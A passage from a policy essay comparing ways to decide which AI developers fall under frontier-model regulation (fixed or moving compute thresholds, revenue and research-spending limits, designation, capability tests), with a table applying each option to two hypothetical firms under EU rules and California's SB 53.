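They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the limit. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. They suggest, among other things, spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against misuse of AI. The $1 billion limit meets Sacks's complaint about burdens on start-ups, but only by exempting small firms even when their models are highly capable.

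Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a company-based rule triggered by compute instead of spending. Training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law. They call this mixed version a possible intermediate step. A more recent article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government supervisor and then the federal courts would hear appeals. The article reports that the executive branch is actively considering such a body, and that critics fear industry would capture it or that it would produce stifling rules. The body could presumably revise its rules faster than a legislature, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer" to decide who belongs.

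### Whom each option covers

The table assumes that the small firm has revenue below $500 million and spends far less than $1 billion on research, while the large firm exceeds the revenue limit. The last column shows what would happen to the weather model if the law did not require models to be general.

| Option | Small firm's capable model (5 × 10^24) | Large firm's weather model (2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
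| The EU's 10^25, unchanged | Not covered | Covered |
| An agency raises 10^25 to 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Yearly review of California's 10^26 | Not covered unless the Legislature cuts the number more than 20-fold | Not covered unless it cuts the number more than fivefold |
| 10^25, rising 49 percent a year with price-performance | Not covered | Covered for about 21 months |
| 10^25, falling threefold a year with efficiency | Covered after about 8 months | Covered |
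| A tenth of the largest run, now about 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^25 or revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Designation and rebuttal | Covered if officials notice it | Covered unless the firm rebuts the presumption |
| Tests of general capability | Covered if someone tests it | Not covered |
| $1 billion spent on general AI research | Not covered | Company covered only if it also spends that much on general models |

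Only a falling threshold, designation and capability tests would cover the small firm. A falling threshold would also cover every other general model of that size, most of them harmless. Designation and capability tests are more selective, but they depend on someone examining a model that has not crossed any threshold. A generality requirement would exclude the weather model in every row, although a company-based rule could still cover the large firm because of its other work.

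### The case for a simple number

None of these alternatives is clearly better as a first filter, where some errors are acceptable. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called training compute the most suitable metric then available for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, still thought other metrics did worse on the qualities a regulator needs, such as being measurable before release.

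A fixed threshold is also harder to lobby over, because every review gives companies another chance to ask for a favorable number. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own companies, and American officials once set an export limit at exactly the speed of a popular server. If the threshold doesn't change, companies can plan years ahead, and regulators can compare one year's models with the next.

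As more models cross a compute threshold, governments can keep the threshold and change the duties attached to it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests making the duties lighter for less risky models while the regulator expands. The Commission might ask most companies with models above 10^25 FLOP for a short notice and save its 36 evaluators for the most capable models. It could change those priorities every month if necessary, whereas it has already spent more than a year discussing an amendment to the threshold. The threshold would then determine which companies must report, without implying that models become dangerous at that point.

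This still leaves out the small firm. Erben and colleagues argue that the EU's threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate models below it. They also observe that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less on training, which would keep the leading companies above a fixed threshold. Anthropic's announcement in December 2026 casts doubt on this for a threshold of 10^26, but less so for one of 10^25.

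The case for a fixed number is therefore stronger in the EU than in California. California's threshold is ten times higher, and officials there cannot designate a model below it. If the small firm were Californian, its model would stay outside SB 53 until the Legislature changed the law.
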